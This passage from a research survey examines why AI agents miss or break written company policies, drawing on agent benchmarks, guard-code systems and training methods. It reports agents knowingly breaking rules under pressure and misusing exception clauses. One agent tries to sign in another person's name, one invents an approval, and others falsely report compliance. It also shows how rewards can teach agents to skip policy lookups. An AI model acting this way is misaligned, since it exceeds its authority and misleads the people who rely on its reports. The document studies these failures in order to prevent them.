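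One experiment could examine all three causes of an agent's failure to open a binding rule. The tester places a rule that contradicts habit in either a small or a large set of policies. The tester then asks some agents only to name the governing policy, some to name it and then do the task, and the rest just to do the task. Two or more models go through every combination of set size and instruction.

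If a model names the right policy when that is its only job but not when it also has to do the task, a separate preselection step is worth trying. If it can't name the policy even then, the operator should rewrite the descriptions first. If it names the policy, starts the task and still doesn't open the file, neither change is likely to be enough.

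## Rules that are read and then broken

Opening the right document helps only if the agent then follows it. Most runs of the banking tasks failed even when the agent was given every required document, though broken rules were only one cause. To estimate how much improving lookup could help, an operator needs to know how often agents break rules they have already read.

### The same rule in a document and in the user's request

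*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 97 office scenarios set in seven fictional organisations. In each, a user hands over a task and leaves. The agent can finish the task only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to waive. Anyone who could approve an exception is away, so the agent must either break the rule or stop short and report. In one scenario, a research grant payment needs two signatures and has only one.

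Each scenario has three versions. In the first, the rule is in one section of an internal document, and the work tools show whether it applies. For example, the document requires two signatures, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. In the second, the user states the same rule in the request. In the third, a control, no rule forbids the action. A program checks whether the agent changed the item that the rule protects.

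The researchers also varied the pressure to finish. In the pressure condition, the system prompt told the agent to keep working until the task was complete, and the user's message ended with a similar sentence. If the agent stopped early, the harness sent it back to work, up to six times. Twelve open-weight models attempted two variants of each scenario.

| Where the agent found the rule | Runs that broke it, without pressure | Runs that broke it, with pressure |
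|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Agents that broke a document rule had usually seen it before they started work. Under pressure, agents broke a document rule in 1,016 runs. In 999 of these (98.3%), the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. It appeared later in eight runs and not at all in the other nine. If the agents in those 17 runs had read the rule first and obeyed it, the violation rate would have fallen only from 43.6% to 42.9%.

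That tiny gain applies only to tasks like these. The request pointed the agent to the document, so the benchmark barely tested whether an agent would decide to look. Better lookup could help more in χ-Bench, where agents had to search the handbook without such direction and left many required policies unopened.

Agents break rules in a document much more often than rules stated by the user, which Lee and colleagues attribute to agents giving more weight to instructions. But the user's request also names the items that the rule covers, while an agent with the document has to combine the rule with what the tools show. Some of the extra violations may come from failing to do this.

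### Models that mostly comply and models that mostly don't

The averages hide a sharp split between six models with high violation rates and six with low ones.

| Models | Document rule, no pressure | Document rule, pressure | User's rule, no pressure | User's rule, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (two), Gemma 4 (three), Muse Glimmer 30B | 61.0% | 80.2% | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek (two), Qwen 3.8 (two), GLM 5.3 (two) | 3.4% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% |

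The models fell into two groups, both far from the 43.6% average. Under pressure, the high-rate models broke between 72.2% and 89.7% of the document rules, and the low-rate models between 1.0% and 14.4%. Size doesn't explain the split, since gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate and the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B broke only 6.7%. The models divide by developer, which suggests that training matters, but the benchmark can't show which part of the training made the difference.

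The low-rate models weren't just refusing to act. In the control version, they took the action in 90 to 94% of runs.

The value of better lookup therefore depends heavily on the model. An agent running on GLM 5.3 broke two document rules in 194 runs under pressure, so if such an agent breaks a rule in practice, a missed lookup is a likely cause. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b broke 174, and getting it to open more rules would probably prevent few violations when a rule blocks its task. The researchers didn't test any proprietary models.

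### What agents wrote before they broke the rule

Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify the transcripts of 178 violations from tasks where the agent broke the rule only under pressure. In 87 of the 98 violations that involved a document rule, the agent had stated the rule in its reasoning before acting.

In 63 of the 178 violations, the agent used an exception option meant for other circumstances, usually after the tool had blocked the normal route. In the grant payment scenario, Gemma 4 12B first tried to sign in an authorised person's name, but the tool rejected this. The agent then stopped and reported the missing signature. After the harness told it a second time to continue, the agent noted that the exception was for re-sending payments the bank had returned, then used it anyway. When the user had stated the rule, the same model kept refusing to pay across all six messages.

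Another 66 violations look more like accidents. In 37, the agent made the change as a test or by mistake. In the other 29, it misidentified the protected item or ran a bulk command that included it. So more than a third of the sample may have involved no decision to break the rule.

Agents gave the user's goal as a reason in 83% of the violations. In 23% they reasoned that the tool allowed the action, and in 20% they assumed that the tool would block anything wrong. A builder who leaves a forbidden action technically possible may therefore give the agent a reason to take it. Reasoning about the conflict was no safeguard, since agents weighed it in writing in 75% of the violations, compared with 61% of the runs on the same tasks where they stopped without pressure.

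The pressure increased violations mainly through the instruction to finish. In half of the 439 pairs of runs where a model broke the rule only under pressure, it did so before the harness first sent it back to work. When the harness gave agents another turn without an instruction to continue, violations rose significantly in only one of 24 comparisons.

### Agents that read the consent guide

BABA-Bench, the patient-advocacy benchmark, gives its agents the titles and descriptions of 15 playbooks at the start, one of which explains when they need a patient's consent. Vasudevan and colleagues report that agents read this playbook in 76% of runs. Averaged over nine models, permission incidents, such as sharing a patient's details without consent, occurred in 29% of the runs in which the agent read the playbook and 39% of the runs in which it did not. The harness kept the playbook in the context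 once the agent had opened it, so the text was still there when later incidents occurred.

If reading the playbook caused the whole difference, getting every agent to read it would lower the share of runs with an incident from about 31% to 29%. The agent had read the playbook in an estimated 70% of the runs with an incident. Both estimates are rough, because they apply the 76% for all runs to the nine-model averages.

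The agents chose whether to read the guide, so the 10-point difference may not be the effect of reading it. More careful agents may both read the guide and ask for consent, which would exaggerate the benefit of reading. Agents may also open the guide more often in cases that need many permissions, which would hide some of the benefit. A researcher could test the effect of reading by putting the guide into the context of a random half of the runs.

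The playbook gives general procedure but doesn't list the permissions a particular case requires. Agents tended to miss the same permissions repeatedly. When a model had a permission incident in a case, it had one in at least two of its three attempts 68% of the time. In the mobility scooter case, all 16 runs that reached the required outcomes submitted the same false patient authorisation on a consent form. In one of them, Claude Opus 5 asked the patient for consent but didn't work out everything the form required. It confirmed on the form that the patient had reviewed when the consent ended and how to withdraw it, although it had never raised either point.

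### Handbooks of up to 124 pages

*HANDBOOK.md* tests agents on 65 office tasks in ten fictional companies. Each task has its own altered handbook of 20 to 124 pages. A program checks an average of 12.7 requirements per task, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. In July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best score may well be higher now.

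The benchmark's failure analysis reports that agents in failed runs found the handbook, quoted it and cited the sections they claimed to have followed, but it doesn't count how many failures occurred because the agent never opened the relevant section. Many requests told the agent to use the handbook, and the harness returned even long files in full, so an agent that read the whole file would have had every rule in its context. An agent that searched for keywords could still have missed some.

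Surge AI, the company that built the benchmark, describes three failures in detail. In one, a vice president emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. The handbook requires written authorisation from one of two named people, and the vice president is not one of them. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in all three trials. In one trial it searched for the authorisation, found none and went ahead.

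In the second failure, a $7,500 expense needed a manager's approval. Claude Opus 4.8 found an approval message and looked up five accounts to see who had posted it. The junior analyst who had spent the money had posted it, but the model mistook the analyst for the finance controller and cleared the expense. It had read the rule and retrieved the right facts, so reading the handbook again would not have corrected the error.

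In the third case, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a treatment request with a lab result that was one day too old. The agent never opened the lab file, although the file's name contained the date. The agent failed to check a fact, and Surge AI's account doesn't establish whether it had read the time limit.

Many failed runs missed only one requirement. Allowing one unmet requirement raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting from 21.9% to about 46%. The missed requirement was often important, such as an approval or a hold.

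### One stated decision and a long task

These failure rates seem hard to reconcile with DelegationBench, where three models given a written rule decided correctly in 97.3 to 100% of cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 97.3% in DelegationBench but passed only 3.1% of the handbook runs, even though its reasoning setting was higher in those runs.

Pochampally's main test of written rules had 96 cases. Each prompt contained a rule with one or two conditions, along with all the facts and the details needed to make the tool call. For example, a calendar rule might allow the agent to move a meeting if every attendee is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. The model either acted or asked for approval. No model attempted a forbidden action, and apart from a few unreadable responses, every error was an unnecessary request for approval. In a separate test with five model families,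 models acted without a policy's required approval in only 2 of 600 cases.

A handbook task gives a model many more chances to fail. A model that met each of 12.7 requirements 97.3% of the time, independently, would meet all of them in about 71% of runs (0.973^12.7). That accounts for part of the difference, but 71% is still about twice the best handbook score and far above Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's 3.1%.

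Pochampally's prompts also picked out the rule, supplied the facts, and presented asking the user a question as a normal response. An agent with a handbook has no user to ask, and it has to find the rules itself among dozens of pages, gather facts over an average of 30 tool calls, and recall the right rule when it acts.

A longer policy alone doesn't seem to cause the errors. Pochampally took 17 decisions from τ-bench's retail tasks and gave the three models the benchmark's full policy, which is a few pages long. All three made every decision correctly. But the prompt treated the customer's identity and the order's status as already checked, so the models had only one decision left to make in each case.

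Long tasks do not always lead to violations either. Without pressure, the agents in Unfinished-Bench broke user-stated rules in only 4.7% of runs, although the median run on the tasks with a rule took 22 tool calls. The user had stated the rule and named the items it covered, much as Pochampally's prompts did.

An experiment in BABA-Bench supports the same explanation. Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a list of steps that would safely complete each case, including the consents to obtain. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. The agents still had to carry out a long task but no longer had to work out which permission each step required.

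A high score on stated decisions is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a rule. An operator still has to test whether the model recognises during a job that the rule applies to its next action, and whether it will leave the job unfinished if the rule requires that.

### Splitting a failure rate by stage

An operator can find out what better lookup would achieve by sorting failures by where they began. The operator collects the runs in which the agent took an action that a rule forbade, and puts each run in the first category that fits.

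1. **Never opened.** The governing rule does not appear in the agent's context at any point.
2. **Opened too late.** The rule appears only after the action.
3. **Fact not checked.** The agent had the rule but missed a fact check.
4. **Misread.** The agent had the rule and the facts, but misstated a condition or wrongly concluded that the rule did not cover the case.
5. **Read but overridden.** The agent recognised that the rule forbade the action and took it anyway.

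A script can use the log to identify the first two categories, and the replay method for near-misses can find the third. Telling the last two apart requires reading the agent's reasoning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop's agent receives 1,000 refund requests that the policy requires it to refuse. It opens the policy in time for 900 of them, and it pays 200 of the 1,000.

| Stage | Wrong refunds (invented) | Share of wrong refunds | Share of all requests |
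|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened | 70 | 35% | 7% |
| Opened too late | 10 | 5% | 1% |
| Fact not checked | 20 | 10% | 2% |
| Misread | 40 | 20% | 4% |
| Read but overridden | 60 | 30% | 6% |
| Total | 200 | 100% | 20% |

Perfect lookup would prevent about 67 of the 80 failures in the top two rows, because the agent sometimes opens the policy and then breaks it. When it opened the policy in time, it still paid 120 of 900 requests, or 13.3%. At that rate, perfect lookup would still leave about 13 wrong refunds among the 100 requests where the agent had not opened the policy in time. The total would fall from 200 wrong refunds to about 133, a reduction of a third, compared with 40% if all 80 failures were prevented.

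This estimate assumes that the 100 requests were no harder than the others. The operator can check this by running those 100 again with the policy in the prompt. If the agent wrongly pays 30 of them instead of 13, better lookup will prevent fewer wrong payments than estimated.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent misread a rule or overrode it. In 30% of the violations that Lee and colleagues classified, the agent claimed that an exception applied. It may have misunderstood the exception, or it may have decided to finish the task first and then looked for a justification. Lee and colleagues ran their model judge twice on 21 transcripts and got largely the same labels, but the model could have made the same mistakes both times. Two people should label a sample independently and compare their results.

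If the reasoning never mentions the rule, or the harness doesn't record the reasoning, the operator can copy the run as it stood just before the action and ask the agent whether the policy permits what it is about to do. A wrong answer suggests that the agent misread the rule. A correct answer means that the agent could apply the rule, but not whether it had forgotten the rule or chosen to ignore it, because the question itself is a reminder.

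As in χ-Bench, the agent's final report can be false. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of 20 violations. In another run, Muse Glimmer 30B was handling a regulatory return that still needed the finance chief's signature. It added a note that the chief had approved the return by email, submitted the return, and presented the invented approval as fact in its report.

Broad labels can also hide the stage at which an agent failed. *Demystifying Agent Skills* found that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of runs with a skill, about a quarter of the runs that went wrong. Because that figure combines the two failures, an operator can't tell from it how many of those agents would have benefited from opening the skill sooner.

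The operator also needs enough failures to sort. If 6 of 20 failures are overrides, the 95% confidence interval for their true share runs from about 12% to 54%. With 60 of 200, it narrows to 24% to 37%.

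## Supplying or enforcing the rule instead of waiting for the agent to ask

If most of an agent's wrong actions happen because it never opened the applicable rule, the operator can stop relying on the agent to open it. The harness can add the rule to the agent's context, a program can check the action against the rule, or the operator can train the model on the rule. Each option still requires finding the right rule, but moves that work to an earlier step or to a person who has to keep a second copy of the rules up to date.

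### The whole rulebook in the prompt

Putting every rule in the system prompt is the obvious choice when a policy is a few pages long, but it worked badly for the bank's 698 documents. When Shi and colleagues tested this approach, the two best models, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro, completed only about 12% of the tasks.

GPT-5.2 completed about half as many tasks this way as it did by searching. Gemini 3 Pro lost much less because it completed only 13 to 16% of the tasks with search. Both did far better when given only the required documents, so the irrelevant ones, about 97% of the collection for an average task, greatly reduced performance. A firm with a shorter rulebook would have less irrelevant text, and newer models may cope with it better, so the 12% indicates a risk with large collections rather than a general limit.

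The cost is easier to predict. If a conversation takes ten model calls, sending 195,000 tokens with each call costs $5.85 at $3 per million tokens. If the provider caches the text and charges a tenth of the price for it after the first call, the total is about $1.11.

Putting even a short policy in the prompt doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a small open-weight model on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the prompt contains the policy. It found that 66.3% of the tool calls that changed the database broke a rule, or 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the rule on customer confirmation.

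### Asking the agent to plan its lookups

An easier change is to tell the agent to plan its lookups before it starts work. In the ten-task experiment by Liu, Chen and Zhang with 1,000 irrelevant skills, this raised recall from 18.6% to 44.6%, and the share of runs that opened no skill fell from 62.2% to 15.7%.

Still, only 25.8% of runs opened every skill the task needed, compared with 52.2% when there were no irrelevant skills. In one failed run, MiniMax M2.5 wrote a step-by-step plan for a data visualisation without mentioning any skill, and it never opened the one it needed. Opening only some of the needed documents helps less when they contain rules than when they contain know-how, because a single unread exception can make the whole action wrong.

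The instruction adds a sentence to the prompt and a short plan to the output, but the harness still sends all the descriptions at every step. Liu, Chen and Zhang recommend narrowing the list instead of strengthening the prompt. On these ten tasks, however, having a model choose the skills in advance raised recall only to 50.4%, about six points higher than planning did, so an operator can reasonably try the instruction first.

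### Choosing the rules before the agent starts

In preselection, a separate step chooses a short list of skills and passes it to the agent. Liu, Chen and Zhang compared three ways of doing this. In the first, a language model reads the name and description of every skill and picks up to five. The second uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and picks the five skills whose embeddings are closest to the task's. The third combines the two: a model writes several search queries, an embedding search collects candidates for each, and a model makes the final choice.

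The table shows the results on 82 tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills, averaged over three open-weight models.

| Who chooses | Needed skills chosen | Needed skills opened | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs | Tokens per run | Median delay before work starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, while working | – | 27.4% | 38.6% | 1.97 million | none |
| A model | 73.9% | 62.0% | 51.6% | 0.55 million | 19 seconds |
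| An embedding search | 74.1% | 58.6% | 46.5% | 0.50 million | not measured |
| Both | 81.9% | 67.1% | 52.8% | 0.55 million | 41 seconds |

All three methods raised the success rate. The combined method found the most skills, but it led to only slightly more solved tasks than the model alone and took twice as long to choose. The embedding search found as many needed skills as the model did but led to fewer solved tasks. It always returned five skills, so it included more irrelevant ones, and it may also have missed the most important skills.

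The best method depends on the size of the library. With ten irrelevant skills, agents that chose for themselves solved 54.3% of the tasks, slightly more than with any kind of preselection. With 100, preselection by a model raised success from 49.4% to 54.9%. With 10,000, the full list was too long for a model to read, and the combined method solved 50.4% of the tasks, against 41.5% for the embedding search.

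Preselection cut the token count by almost three quarters because the harness stopped sending a thousand descriptions at every step. The delay hardly mattered in runs that lasted about 17 minutes, but a customer in a chat would notice it. At the two cents a second assumed for the refund agent, 41 seconds would cost 82 cents, or 16 times the price of an ordinary lookup. The team measured the two methods at different times, so differences in how busy the model provider was may have affected the comparison.

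The main weakness is that an agent can't open a skill that the preselector left out. The tasks needed 2.52 skills on average, and with 1,000 irrelevant skills present, the three methods passed on between 1.78 and 1.97 of the needed skills. Three tasks needed six or seven skills, more than the limit of five. The banking tasks need 18.6 documents on average, so a limit of five would make most of them impossible.

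Raising the limit doesn't help with rules that become relevant later, because the preselector receives only the opening request. In one of the banking scripts Shi and colleagues describe, the simulated customer waits until the agent has frozen three debit cards and then mentions finding one of them in a jacket pocket. Nothing in the first message would lead a preselector to include the rules for a card that has been found. The same problem arises when the governing rule depends on a fact the agent has yet to retrieve.

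Agents also did not open some of the skills that the preselector had chosen correctly. If the rules are binding, the harness can avoid this by pasting in the full text of the chosen documents instead of their names. Twenty documents of the bank's average length total about 5,600 tokens.

### Choosing again during the run

Several recent systems repeat the choice as the work proceeds, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) calls context-aware dynamic selection. *Imagine Before Acting* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDreamer, a system in which the agent stops before each action to state what ability the current step requires and whether an available skill provides it. The harness repeats the instruction to do this after every five actions, because the agent may pay less attention to it as the context grows.

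Adding this step on 84 tasks raised the share of runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash opened at least one skill from 54.8% to 77.4%, but its completion rate rose only from 38.5% to 41.4%, or by about two tasks. GPT-5.5 already opened a skill in 95.2% of runs and improved by less than a point. SkillDreamer also uses the same five candidate skills throughout the run, so it can prompt the agent to open one it had ignored but can't add one that the first search missed.

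*Skill Adapter* (2026) describes a system that updates the candidate skills during the task. The main model divides the task into steps that depend on one another, and a second model prepares skills for the next steps while the agent works on the current one. If the inputs or the environment change, the second model can replace the skills it chose. Preparing skills in parallel should also spare the agent much of the wait.

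*The Router Within* (2026) uses the agent's own model to select skills. It compares the model's internal activations for the task with stored activations for each skill, then has the model examine the best candidates in full. This keeps the rest of the library out of the context, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model through an API usually lacks.

With rules, the tool call itself gives the operator a simpler cue for choosing again. If the operator lists the policies that govern each tool, the harness can pause the agent's first refund call, supply the refund policies and let the agent reconsider. This works however the conversation led to a refund. The hard part is making the list, and software that turns policies into guard code has to make one too.

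### How ToolGuard builds and runs its checks

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolGuard, an IBM system that writes guard code from a policy document before the agent serves any customers. The near-miss detector also uses this kind of code.

1. A language model reads the policy and the tool descriptions and lists the rules that govern each tool. It then searches for rules it missed, splits compound rules into single conditions and merges duplicates.
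2. The model decides whether a program could check each rule before the tool runs, using the call's arguments, the conversation and data from other tools. It sets the remaining rules aside with an explanation for a human expert.
3. For each rule that a program can check, the model writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't. An expert can correct the rules and examples at this point.
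4. A model turns the examples into software tests and writes a guard for each tool. It revises the code until every test passes or it runs out of attempts.

For example, the airline's cancellation tool gets a guard that checks whether the customer booked within the past 24 hours, whether the airline cancelled the flight, whether an economy ticket has insurance, and whether the customer has confirmed the cancellation.

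In the run stage, the harness runs the guard just before the tool. If the guard finds no violation, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives an explanation of the rule the call would have broken and has to revise its plan. Even an agent that never thought to look up the rule therefore receives it before the call can break it.

The team tested ToolGuard on the 22 airline tasks in τ-bench where the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Average success rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks the agent completed in all ten attempts rose from five to eleven. Repeating the whole policy before each action and asking the agent to reconsider raised that number only to six. The agent already had the policy in its prompt, so this comparison shows that a reminder adds little but doesn't show how much supplying an unread rule would add.

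None of the 22 tasks was an ordinary permitted request, so the experiment doesn't show how often the guards would obstruct honest customers. A separate set of 61 hand-written tests gives some idea. Guards written by the best model passed 82% of them on average when a person had prepared the list of rules, and 75% when a model had prepared it. Failures were more common in tests of permitted requests, where faulty code stopped the guard from finishing and so blocked the call.

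The list of rules was also incomplete. On average, the best model found 77% of the passages relevant to a tool. When the team added irrelevant policies to the document, the model's combined score for accuracy and completeness fell from 0.80 to as low as 0.65, which is a bad sign for a firm that wants to convert hundreds of documents automatically.

### How compiled rules go wrong

A faulty guard makes the same error every time it runs. Yu, Kim and Choi found that 37% of the rules a model extracted from the airline policy, and 13% of those from the retail policy, could not work as written. In the retail policy, an instruction to authenticate the customer first became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated. This included the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past the rule.

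Their system, NOMOS, catches such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, and catches others by replaying the rules over old logs. In a telecom policy, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment had become a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. In the replay, this ban blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. An operator with a few weeks of logs can run the same replay on any guard before using it.

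With the surviving rules in force, the share of database changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. Each check takes microseconds and needs no model call. The airline agent also made 116 changes instead of 353, so part of its compliance came from doing less, although its task success did not fall. These figures cover only rules the researchers had encoded for scoring, and the agent could have broken others.

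### Rules that code can't check

Guard code runs only when the agent calls a tool. As Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge, it can't catch an agent that fails to cancel a flight when the policy requires it. It also can't control what the agent tells the customer, unless messages go through a tool that has its own guard.

Other rules depend on what somebody meant. A program can compare dates, but it can't easily tell whether a customer asked for a cancellation or only asked about one. *VeriGuard* (2025) uses a language model to extract such details from the conversation and passes them to the guard code. The model can make mistakes, so correct code can still receive a wrong value.

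*Think Before You Act* (2026) uses a small judge model to assign probabilities to "yes" and "no" for these questions, and code to check the facts in the records. The following results come from one run of the 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Check before each change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Every change sent back once, whatever it was | 50% |
| Judge model only | 57% |
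| Code only | 68% |
| Code and judge model | 72% |

Code accounts for most of the gain. The judge adds four points, or two tasks, and costs less than a fifth of a cent per task. On the airline tasks, the number of tasks solved in all three runs rose for four of the six agents tested and fell for two. With gpt-oss-120b, simply sending every change back once helped as much as the full check.

Even a perfect policy check would miss many errors. Of 101 incorrect changes in the development logs, 42 failed none of the compiled questions, because the questions covered the policy and not what the customer had asked for. The system also lets an action through without another check after the agent has revised it twice. That keeps conversations moving, but an operator shouldn't allow it for irreversible actions.

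### Training the policy into the model

In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove the policy from the prompt and leave a short code that identifies it. They first train the model on material generated from the policy, including paraphrases, questions and answers, and simulated cases that require working through its conditions. They then fine-tune it on up to 30,000 worked examples of complete tasks. Replacing the policy with the code shortened the input by up to 97.3% on their synthetic tasks.

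The reported gains of up to 41% and 22% are percentage-point increases over fine-tuning alone. Success rose from 3% to 44% with 1,000 examples and the simplest conditions, and from 17% to 39% with 10,000 examples and the most complex conditions. A builder will care more about the comparison with leaving the policy in the prompt, which the table shows for Qwen3-32B after training on 30,000 examples.

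| Levels of nested conditions | Policy in the prompt | Fine-tuning alone | Full training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| 2 | 62% | 42% | 57% |
| 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |

Training worked almost as well as putting the policy in the prompt. But Qwen2.5-32B, an older model, could hardly use the policy in its prompt, and training raised its success on the hardest version from 1% to 85%. On τ-bench's retail tasks, Qwen3-32B succeeded on 27.0% with the policy in the prompt and 28.7% after training, while using 34.8% less input. The difference in success was about two tasks.

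The results were much worse when the rules changed. On the hardest version, Qwen3-32B completed 53% of tasks with the current policy in its prompt. After training on one policy, it completed only 5 to 8% when a new policy replaced the old one, and 9 to 25% when new rules overrode part of it. With fine-tuning alone, it completed 0 to 2% after a full replacement and none after a partial override. The model kept following the old rules out of habit. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) ran a similar test, with the changed rules in the prompt, and found that its own training method performed better than the alternatives it tried.

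More fine-tuning also made the model worse at answering questions about the policy. Its score fell from 59 out of 100 after 1,000 examples to 13 after 30,000. A model with the policy in its prompt scored 76. An operator who asks a fine-tuned agent which rule it applied may get a poor answer, and can't find the rule in the log either, because the agent never opened a document.

Training doesn't remove the need to find the right policy either. The prompt must still contain the correct identifying code, and Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that a search or routing system will supply it. They considered retrieving individual passages instead, but one graph-based search system failed on all 100 queries in a preliminary test. It missed rules only loosely connected to the request, such as baggage allowances when a customer books a ticket. The test result covers only one system, and agents in the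 banking tasks did much better with an ordinary search tool.

A model that receives the rule's text with each case has less to unlearn. *BabelSafe* (2026) trained a safety filter in two stages, adding new rules in the second, and supplied the relevant rules each time the filter ran. The filter scored almost the same on old and new rules. This shows that it retained both sets, but because it had trained on the new rules, the test doesn't show whether it could apply a rule it had never seen.

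### A worked choice for a firm with 700 documents

Suppose a firm has 700 policy documents about as long as the bank's, ten of which change each week. Its agent chats with customers and can take three irreversible actions: closing an account, sending money abroad and erasing a customer's data. Fifteen documents govern these actions, and another ten apply to every conversation. These assumed numbers are enough to rule out two of the options.

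Putting everything in the prompt would cost up to $5.85 per conversation and might halve the agent's success rate. Training the policies into the model would require retraining and retesting it every week, and it might keep applying last week's rules. The firm can divide the documents among the other methods.

| Documents | How the firm applies them | When one changes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 on irreversible actions | Guard code, then approval by staff | Staff decide alone until someone has updated and replayed the guard |
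| 10 that apply to every conversation | System prompt | Edit the prompt |
| 675 others | The harness supplies them by topic and by tool | Update the search index and the list for each tool |

Guard code is worth maintaining for the irreversible actions because only 15 of the 700 documents govern them. If changes fall evenly across the collection, one of these 15 will change about once every five weeks (10 × 15/700 is 0.21 a week). Guards for all 700 documents would need about ten updates a week, each of which could introduce a rule that blocks the wrong calls. A person should list the rules for these guards, since the automatic list missed about a quarter of the passages even in a short policy. The harness should also store the version of the document each guard came from, so that it can stop an outdated guard from approving anything.

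Staff approval covers the rules that code can't check. If an approval costs $10 and a wrong action loses $5,000, approval pays for itself when it stops more than one wrong action per 500 approvals. The firm can afford staff approval only because it has few such actions.

For the other 675 documents, speed matters because a customer is waiting. An embedding search on the opening message can supply the text of twenty documents, which adds about 17 cents over ten model calls even without caching. The harness should search again when the customer asks for something new, and it should supply a tool's governing policies before the agent first uses that tool. The agent also needs to keep its own search tool, because the embedding search and each tool's list of policies will both miss some rules. The combined preselection method would probably find more, but it takes 41 seconds, which is too long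 for a chat. The method would suit claims that the agent processes overnight.

Each weekly change should come with at least one test conversation whose correct result differs under the old and new rules. If the agent gives the old result, the firm can check the log to see whether the new document reached the agent's context. If the document didn't, the firm should correct the index or the list for that tool. If it did, supplying more documents won't help, and the firm should consider a guard for that action even though staff could reverse it.

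## Training an agent to look up rules

A developer who trains a policy into a model has to retrain the model whenever the policy changes. The developer can instead train the model only to open the current policy before acting.

Developers teach such habits mainly through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each training task several times, and a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that steps from high-scoring attempts become more likely and steps from low-scoring ones less likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same task. The developer doesn't have to specify the right steps, but the agent learns whatever behaviour raises the reward, even if the developer didn't intend it.

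### How rewarding outcomes can teach skipping

Suppose a run scores 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one, and opening the policy subtracts 0.10. An agent that opens the policy acts correctly in 98% of tasks, so it averages 0.98 − 0.10, or 0.88. If the agent's default is right in 90% of the training tasks, skipping the policy averages 0.90. Training will then favour skipping, even though opening the policy would prevent four out of five wrong actions. If the default is right in only 60% of the tasks, skipping averages 0.60, and training will favour opening the policy.

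The mix of training tasks therefore determines whether the agent learns to look up the policy. In this example, it learns to skip the lookup when the default is right in more than 88% of tasks. An agent that could recognise the exceptions would open the policy only for those, but it can't tell from a customer's request that a private rule is unusual. Ordinary customer conversations may well be a bad training mix, because a shop's rules probably agree with common practice in most of them.

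The 0.10 penalty for a lookup is also far too high for most rules. If a five-cent lookup protects a $60 refund, the penalty on this scale should be less than 0.001, and looking up the rule would score higher on average until the default was right in about 97.9% of tasks. Scoring every failure as 0 causes a similar problem because it treats a wrong deletion as no worse than a wrong $1 credit. A developer can correct both problems by setting rewards in proportion to what each lookup and mistake would cost the firm.

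Even when lookups carry no penalty, the agent may not learn that they help. If it opens the policy in 5% of runs and makes eight attempts at each task, about 34% of tasks will have at least one run with a lookup (1 − 0.95⁸). If the default is right in 90% of tasks, a lookup can improve the result in only the other 10%. Only about 3% of tasks would then provide a training signal that favours lookups.

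### A test on Medicare policies

In *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay came closest to training policy lookup directly. They trained a small neural network to choose among 186 passages from Medicare coverage policies on ten medical procedures. At each step, the network opened one of ten candidate passages or stopped. A rule-based program then approved, denied or held the request, using only the opened passages. A correct decision added 1 to the network's score, a wrong one subtracted 1, and each opened passage subtracted 0.1.

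| How the network chose passages | Correct decisions | Steps per request | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 92.0% | 20.0 | −1.06 |
| Direct preference optimization | 92.0% | 10.6 | −0.12 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 62.5% | 3.4 | +0.01 |
| No training, always five passages | 62.0% | 6.0 | −0.26 |

The network with the highest reward got more than a third of the requests wrong. For brain MRI, where the search results contained many passages about other procedures, it decided 16% of requests correctly, compared with 74% for the two networks that read more. The reward favoured early stopping only because of the penalty for each passage. With any penalty below about 0.08 per passage, the network that took 10.6 steps would have earned a higher reward than the one that stopped early, with the same behaviour.

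The experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that a language model can produce a plausible decision without looking anything up. The program that made the decisions had no prior tendencies that could lead it to do this. The test requests also covered the same ten procedures as the training requests, so the results don't show how the network would handle unfamiliar policies.

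We know of no study in which researchers trained a language-model agent to open a firm's rules before it acts, although some have trained agents to search legal texts. The best available evidence comes from agents trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia or the web.

### What search training has achieved

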